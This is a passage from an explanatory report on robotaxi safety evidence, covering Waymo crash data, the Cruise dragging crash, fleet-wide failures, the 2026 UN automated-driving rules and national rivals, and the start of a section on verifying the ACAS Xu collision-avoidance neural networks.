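Waymo's software also keeps changing, so the 271 million miles don't test any single version. An earlier edition of the same page, with data to December 2025, allows a partial check. It covered 170.7 million miles, and subtracting its totals from the latest ones leaves about 100 million miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026. In those later miles, injury crashes fell from about 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles and airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32, though chance could easily produce either change. The long-run average has therefore been stable through many updates and a new city. But at 4 million miles a week, the fleet has about three injury crashes weekly. If a bad update doubled the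 rate, Waymo would see five or six in the first week, which could also be bad luck. Crashes accumulate too slowly to vet a new release, so the criteria for launching it still matter after hundreds of millions of miles.

Crash rates also leave out failures that hurt nobody, such as taxis that stall and block a street or pass a stopped school bus. Waymo has issued a recall over the school bus problem. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down traffic jams and minor incidents.

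### What the record says about deaths

Waymo pools fatal crashes with serious injuries because it has not driven enough miles to report them separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver. A fleet as dangerous as these human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a one in three chance (*e*⁻¹·¹) of having none.

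The longer record, of 271 million miles, is more informative. Over that distance, the same human rate predicts about six fatal crashes. Any fatal crashes Waymo has had should be among the roughly three in its most serious category. If at most one of those was fatal, the record would already support, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatal-crash rate no worse than the human one. If two were fatal, it would fall just short of that confidence level. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

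Human drivers covering 4 million miles a week would have a fatal crash about every eleven weeks, so a few more years of data should show fairly clearly how Waymo's fatal crash rate compares with theirs on the streets where it drives now. None of its current cities gets much snow, so if Waymo expands to one that does, it will start with very little evidence about deaths there.

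## When a whole robotaxi fleet fails at once

Waymo's crash rates are averages over many millions of miles, so they don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. If the cars stall independently, one stalls about every ten hours and the company sends someone to fetch it. If every stall comes from a fault that all the cars share, the fleet runs without trouble for 10,000 hours on average, or about 14 months, and then all 1,000 cars stop at once. Both fleets average the same number of stalls per car, but only the second can have enough cars stopped at the same time to block traffic across a city.

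Robotaxis are especially prone to common-cause failures like this because the cars in a fleet usually run the same software. Human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. Shared software also lets a company correct an error in every car within days, but an attacker who took over the update system could also tamper with every car.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

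A weakness that every car in a fleet shares may first appear in only one. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, had by its own count driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Then one of its cars ran over a woman in central San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) later filed two reports with a California regulator, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports' timelines. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

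| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk ahead, against her signal | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops | Rising |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
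| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software registers uneven wheel rotation and begins to stop the car | Falling |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had accelerated while the woman was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also tracked the woman and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other.

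Exponent concluded that the second impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman reads a calculation in the same report as showing that braking at −0.78 seconds would have prevented any contact. For a rough check, the table shows that the car took 1.78 seconds to stop from 18.6 mph after the impact. At that average rate of braking, it would have needed about 24 feet to stop from 18.4 mph, but it had only 21.5 feet. If the car had begun braking at once, slightly harder braking would have avoided her, and braking at the same rate would have cut the impact speed to about 6 mph.

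There is less dispute about what happened next. The software used tracking data from just before impact to work out where on the car the collision had occurred. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane, Cruise's usual way of reaching a minimal risk condition. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on after a twentieth of a second.

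Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake and no software fault in the ordinary sense, which makes this a SOTIF hazard. It also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put. The car could have dragged her as far as 100 feet, but a check on its wheels made it stop sooner. The software never recognised that a person was underneath.

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun to pull over. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for a remote assistant before moving. He suspects that public anger over stranded Cruise cars had encouraged the designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly.

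Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives meant to disclose it by playing a 45-second video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and journalists saw a shorter clip without it. But NHTSA received the full video within hours, and San Francisco's police and fire departments watched it and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

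Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. This finding deserves some caution, because the firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, although only one had been in the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

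### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update can also introduce a shared fault. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its red lights and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly stopped and then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why the company's cars did not always stay stopped for school buses. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. It did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, determine that it was in the bus's way and move off while the lights were still flashing.

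The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. The correction stops the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still. It reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash statistics.

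Waymo introduces new software in increments, which limits the number of cars that a bad release can affect at first, but this is a weak defence against rare errors. At a rate of 12 citations in about 50 days among 3,067 cars, a trial of 100 cars for a week would have had only about a 1 in 20 chance of producing one. Violations without a citation would improve the odds of detecting the error, but only if someone noticed them.

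Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described one case in which a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road.

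A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has since added a further violation, on 25 March, to its investigation, Talk1370 reported.

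### The power cut and the queue for help

Remote assistance usually means that a person gives a driverless car information or advice while the car still drives itself. A few people can therefore serve many cars, provided the cars don't all need help at the same time.

Waymo robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. The cut darkened nearly a third of the city and affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a surge of requests created a backlog.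 Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, though Waymo did not say how many. The company suspended the service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

A simple sum shows how quickly such a backlog can form. If each of *N* cars asks for help once every *T* minutes and each request takes *s* minutes, the average number of busy helpers is

$$h = \frac{N s}{T}$$

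With 1,000 cars and one-minute requests once an hour, *h* is about 17. If every car asks every five minutes, it is 200.

Suppose the company has 25 helpers on duty, comfortably enough for an ordinary hour. They can answer 25 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. If a car drives for four minutes between requests and needs one minute of help, it spends the other 35 minutes waiting, and about 875 cars are stopped in the queue at any moment. These numbers are invented, and a real company would withdraw its cars before long, as Waymo did. But a shortage of helpers that is modest in a normal week can leave a fleet nearly motionless in an emergency, even if no car malfunctions.

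Waymo attributed the backlog to confirmation rules it had adopted as a precaution early in its deployment, when its operation was smaller. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and to revise its emergency procedures. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue but leave more decisions to software that every car shares. If that software misjudges dark junctions, more cars will make the same error with nobody checking. Hiring more helpers avoids that problem, but the January school-bus violation shows that a helper can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. US senator Markey (2026) found that standards for these workers vary widely between companies.

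Remote helpers, however many there are, cannot help a car that has no connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account does not mention. An earthquake could do the same on a larger scale. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. California has since passed a law that will require enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

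### When stopping is dangerous

A larger stall, among those with a published count, happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reported, but they did not say what had triggered it. Chinese authorities later suspended new licences for driverless vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension limits fleet growth but does not repair the fault.

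Gioino (2026) reported that some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made some people reluctant to get out, according to GDN Online. The police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

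Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term "minimal risk condition" requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The condition therefore need not be the safest option available, despite its name.

Cruise's cars had three fallbacks, depending on how severe the malfunction was. A car that could still drive reasonably well would pull over at the side of the road. One that had lost part of its main driving system would slow down gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. One that had lost the whole system would brake quickly to a stop in its lane. This ranking is sensible for a single car, but the worse the failure, the less control the car has over where it stops. If a shared fault disables the main driving system across a whole fleet, the cars stop in their lanes, wherever they happen to be.

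The Wuhan cars were a hazard because they stayed in the road, whereas the Cruise car did further harm by moving after the crash, so a single rule that covers both is hard to write. Koopman's advice to wait for a remote assistant after a collision seems right for an isolated crash, since checking under the car is worth a minute's obstruction. In a city-wide emergency, the wait could be much longer and the stationary car might be blocking an ambulance. At the least, a car needs to distinguish a stop after a possible impact with a person from a stop caused by confusion or lost contact. In the first case, it should not move until someone has checked. In the second, it should try to clear the road if it still can.

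### NHTSA's letter on first responders

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that the agency had documented cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to basic signs of danger such as flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones.

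Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from the SOTIF standard, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Cruise's chief executive had used that phrase in 2023 to justify keeping the fleet on the road after the dragging. Companies will find it harder to repeat that excuse after the letter, because any taxi fleet in a large city will encounter fire engines regularly.

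The letter claims a pattern but gives no incident count, so nobody can use it to compare how often robotaxis and human drivers get in the way of ambulances. It told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It did not set a deadline for fixes or require the companies to reply publicly. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) describes Waymo as the letter's obvious target and reports that the company declined to comment. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue by then.

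Morrison said in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive abandoned robotaxis away. He wants to define the driving skills that an automated car must have and to set tests that measure them. A test with one car and a mock fire scene could show whether the car recognises flares and hoses, but not how long it would block the street while several hundred others were waiting for the same remote assistants.

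## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving and its national rivals

Morrison wrote to robotaxi companies asking for solutions, but no US federal regulation sets out what a company must prove before its driverless cars carry passengers. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted the first global rules on this, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Several dozen countries take part in WP.29, including China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and every EU member. The rules require a safety case, much like the one Waymo wrote for itself, and someone outside the company must review it.

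### Two texts for two treaties

WP.29 adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement on type approval, in which a government authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals, so approval in one country lets a manufacturer sell in many.

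Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It binds manufacturers in a country only once that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start that process after the vote, and that a member that cannot adopt the text should tell WP.29 why. Canada, for example, must pass its own regulation before it can enforce the GTR, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

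In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that opt out. Until then, no authority can approve a car under it. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the Regulation will take longer.

The Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record from a website that tracks vehicle rules. Both texts apply to cars that need no driver and cars whose driver must take over on request. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

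### What a manufacturer has to show

The first requirement for approval is a safety management system, which the manufacturer must run from early development until its last car leaves service. The system consists of the procedures and responsibilities through which the company finds and deals with hazards. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the draft GTR, says that independent auditors from inside and outside the company must check the system periodically.

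The Cruise crash suggests that an auditor might check whether a company's communication channels are effective. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging when Cruise met officials, yet in several of those meetings nobody described it aloud. WP.29's experts are still writing guidance on how to interpret the requirements, and some proposals would require less of companies. GlobalAutoRegs lists one that would delete a reference to "effective communication channels" and cover only "the existence of communication channels". Cruise would probably have met the weaker version, since its employees discussed the dragging at length among themselves.

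The manufacturer then defines the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. It tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A computer can run thousands of variations of a scene that a track team could stage only a few times a day, but the results depend on how accurately the program models sensors, tyres and other road users. Manufacturers must therefore show that their simulations are credible. An amendment proposed in June, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have them document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations.

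Suppose a simulator lets a car's lidar detect an obstacle in fog from 60 metres away, but in a track test with the same density of fog the lidar detects it from only 50. A car travelling at 26 metres per second that takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second each second needs 59 metres to stop. It would stop a metre short of the obstacle in every simulated run, but on a real road in the same fog it would hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second. A single comparison with the track test would expose the error, which more simulated runs would only repeat.

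Assessors can ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests if they doubt the evidence. SAE, an engineering society that writes standards, wants the guidance to also cover collisions during road tests and confirmatory tests. Under its proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of each collision and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

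All this evidence goes into the safety case. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, but under the GTR the reviewer may be a designated assessor, depending on national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The system is then not allowed to change itself by learning as it drives, according to Bennett Jones. A paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer sends it to cars. Such a reassessment ought to catch changes like Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars drove off too early at stopped school buses.

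Every car must also carry a tamper-protected recorder for safety-related data. A May proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the event were the Cruise car hitting the woman, that window would include the Nissan hitting her and most of the dragging, but not the last 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

The manufacturer must monitor cars in service and report critical and significant occurrences to the authority, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The recorder should make these reports easier to check, which matters because Jang found that companies' written accounts can mislead.

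### "Unreasonable risk" without a number

A manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk, but the rules do not specify how many crashes per million miles would be unreasonable. The GTR also sets no crash rate for two requirements that Sidley quotes, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid.

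The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance, also in GlobalAutoRegs, this driver is a general concept, and each manufacturer should explain how it applied the comparison. A company may use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours it expects from a careful driver, or a combination. The guidance does not rank these approaches.

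Small choices about the reference driver, such as her reaction time, can decide whether an automated car meets the standard. Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A reference driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after 18.3 metres, so an automated car that hits the child has done worse than the benchmark. If the reference driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, she needs 23.3 metres and hits the child too, so the automated car has met the standard. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer is the first to have to justify the choice of reaction time.

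Companies have just as much leeway in choosing which crash statistics to compare themselves with. For the rate of human injury crashes in San Francisco, a company could use Waymo's figure of 6.71 per million miles or the IIHS study's 1.27. A new robotaxi with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have 70 per cent fewer than human drivers by the first figure and 57 per cent more by the second. Both figures also cover ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, so neither measures the competent and careful driver in the rules.

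The drafters deliberately left out most pass/fail criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A taxi in Phoenix and a lorry on a Swedish motorway face different hazards, so a single set of tests might suit neither. A limit on deaths would be easy to write but impractical to check before launch, because deaths are rare. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, welcomed the technology-neutral approach.

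The missing threshold also causes trouble after launch, when a company has to make the first judgment about which problems to report as unreasonable risks. SAE has proposed that a performance problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A company could defend either reporting or not reporting a fault like Waymo's with school buses, which had caused no known collisions but could have killed a child at the next violation.

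### American self-certification

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards instead of applying for type approval, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls later. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to turn a safety case into one. US officials helped to write the GTR and praised it, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. However, the federal vehicle-safety statute already uses the GTR's phrase "unreasonable risk" to define safety.

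No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives, but some assume that a vehicle has controls for a human driver. Waymo can therefore install its system in cars with a steering wheel and pedals without prior federal approval. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has built a vehicle with neither, so it needs an exemption from NHTSA, which can attach conditions.

AAMVA (2026), an association of the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft GTR's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. But the "competent and careful" driver would be an awkward standard under self-certification. If a European authority accepts a company's interpretation of the phrase, the company can cite that approval when its interpretation is challenged. An American company would have only its own interpretation to rely on, and NHTSA could later reject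 it.

NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance for now. On 31 July 2026, it asked for comments on possible chapters of this guidance, covering safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may release draft chapters as it finishes them. Morrison's separate plan to define driving skills and set tests for them would fit the federal requirement for objective standards much better than a safety case.

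US states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California requires permits and can suspend them, as it did Cruise's. Its new law on communications capacity for remote assistance is narrower than the UN rules. An inspector can check the capacity by counting sessions, without having to decide which risks are unreasonable.

California could lose some of its control over robotaxis under the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026 to expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If Congress passed the act before NHTSA had binding standards for driving, there could be little to replace the control California lost.

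### China's more detailed standard

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told WP.29's working party on automated vehicles that China had worked on the GTR, based its own rules on the draft and added more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs says China published these rules on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for cars, buses and lorries. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars that need a person ready to take over and driverless cars that work within a limited domain.

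The standard specifies how a car should reach a minimal risk condition. If the person in a car of the first kind fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the automated system until they restart the powertrain. A driverless car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on the severity of the failure.

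These requirements are easier to check than a general promise of safe behaviour, because an assessor can stage a sensor failure and watch where the car stops. But they might not have prevented the Wuhan stall. Stopping in the lane could still have complied if the fault was severe enough, and a test with one car would not have shown that a hundred others would stop too.

### What the EU AI Act leaves to other laws

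The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. They also require a safety management system, so European manufacturers will recognise much of the new UN Regulation.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little to this directly. It classifies AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products as high-risk, and makers of most high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight. For motor vehicles and civil aviation, the Act instead works mostly by amending those sectors' laws, so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under them. A carmaker therefore deals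 with its vehicle-approval authority, and an aircraft manufacturer with aviation regulators. The aviation regulators are still developing their own proposals on AI.

This arrangement spares companies from needing two overlapping approvals, and it leaves the judgement to people who know about brakes or flight controls. It also means the Act's requirements apply to driverless cars only once the Commission revises vehicle law to include them.

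The EU's AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so a company that sells the same drone to an army and a surveying firm cannot rely on the exclusion for the civilian version. Any assurance for the army's version has to come from national procurement rules, military testing and the law of armed conflict.

### Safety cases against fixed tests

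The Cruise crash shows why a regulator might prefer a safety case to a list of tests. No standard track test would plausibly have included another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane, so Cruise's software could have passed many ordinary pedestrian tests and still dragged the victim. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the car can safely move after a collision, and a good reviewer could then ask how the software checks that nobody is underneath.

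But the assessor has to think of the question, and Cruise's own engineers apparently had not. Bloomfield and Rushby found that modern aircraft accidents came from missed hazards and wrong requirements, faults that a well-organised document can hide. The manufacturer knows the system better than any assessor and chooses which evidence to present. An assessor can ask for more, but needs enough expertise to know what is missing.

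Mutual recognition spreads this weakness to other countries. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A manufacturer could therefore take its safety case to the least demanding authority that met the requirements, and other countries would normally have to accept the approval.

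Waymo's school-bus fault makes a stronger case for fixed tests. A tester can park a bus with its red lights flashing in front of the car and check whether the car stays stopped for a minute. Anyone can film the test, repeat it and agree on the result. If the faulty release made cars drive off in a substantial share of encounters, a few dozen runs would probably have revealed the fault before any child was at risk.

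But passing a test is weak evidence that rare failures won't happen. The formula for miles without a death also applies to tests. If a car completes 100 runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3 per cent of such encounters. A fleet that met 1,000 school buses a day could still illegally drive past up to about 30 of them. A manufacturer that knows the test in advance can also tune its software to that bus on that track, and the software may then do worse with a bus partly hidden by a lorry.

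A sensible regulator would use both fixed tests and a safety case. A short public list of tests that every new release must pass would catch gross errors with little effort, and without relying on the assessor to think of them. The safety case would have to cover everything else, including rare events and faults shared by a whole fleet. The UN rules let assessors demand tests but specify few themselves, and China has gone further in specifying behaviour that an assessor can check. The United States requires neither a safety case nor a federal driving test.

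WP.29 expects to revise its texts. The motoring federation FIA called them the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. At its present pace, Waymo alone will have driven more than 450 million additional miles by then, which should give the drafters a much better idea of which failures safety cases tend to miss.

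## A neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions

Aviation authorities settled on a combination of documented argument and testing decades before driverless cars needed approval. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, shows how this approach works and why machine learning disrupts it. The system tracks another aircraft and advises its own to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its designers stored the advice in an enormous table. Researchers then compressed the table into small neural networks, and in 2017 a team at Stanford University set out to prove mathematically that the networks would never make certain mistakes.

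### One failure in a billion flight hours

To certify an aircraft system, engineers first list the ways it can fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. A failure is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. On large passenger aircraft, such a failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault must be able to cause it.

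No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate that low by flying. The formula that gave the number of miles Waymo would need without a death also works for hours. At 95 per cent confidence, and with *r* equal to one failure in a billion hours, it gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r} = \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion failure-free hours}$$

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would still take a thousand years, and any significant change to the system would restart the count.

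For hardware, engineers can reach the target by calculation. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same sum is useless for software. A program doesn't wear out, and identical copies of it are open to common-cause failure. Regulators therefore ask software developers for rigour in proportion to the possible harm, not for a measured failure rate. The design assurance level sets how much rigour:

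| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, normally with deaths |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin |
| E | None |

The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, lists the objectives and evidence for each level. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that the standard's central demand is traceability in both directions. Suppose a system must never order a turn when the nearest intruder is more than ten miles away. At level A, engineers trace this requirement forward through high-level and low-level software requirements to lines of source code and the tests that exercise them. They also trace every piece of code back to the requirement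 that justifies it. Code that no requirement justifies counts against the developer, even if it works perfectly. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must review much of the evidence.

The argument that rigour makes software safe is indirect, because nobody has shown by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The best support for this argument is the record Bloomfield and Rushby cite, in which no failure of verification has caused an accident in a modern aircraft.

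### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities and each outcome has a penalty. The penalty is large for a collision and small for an unnecessary turn. A computer works backwards through the possible encounters to find the expected penalty for every action in every situation, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest expected penalty.

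Seven variables describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five possible pieces of advice, called advisories, are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180. It still held five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying a new computer for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the team wanted something under 120 megabytes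 that would run on existing equipment.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error in the scores, worked poorly because even a small error can change the advice. If a weak left turn scores 10.0 and a strong left turn 10.2, where lower is better, an error of 0.3 can reverse their order. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. This raised the network's agreement with the table's turning advice from 72 to 74 per cent of cases to between 90 and 94 per cent.

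In millions of simulated encounters, the neural network did better than the table it compresses on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. It can outperform the table because the table's outputs jump abruptly from one grid point to the next, whereas the network's vary smoothly between them.

A later version replaced the single network with 45 small ones to make the system faster. Each network handles one of the five possible previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time to lose vertical separation. It takes the other five variables as inputs and has 300 internal nodes and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes.

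*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification methods for such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them went well, the same formula would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 2 per million encounters like the simulated ones. A network can also give a wrong answer at a point between two tested ones. The Stanford team wanted to check every point in a region at once.

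### How Reluplex looks for a counterexample

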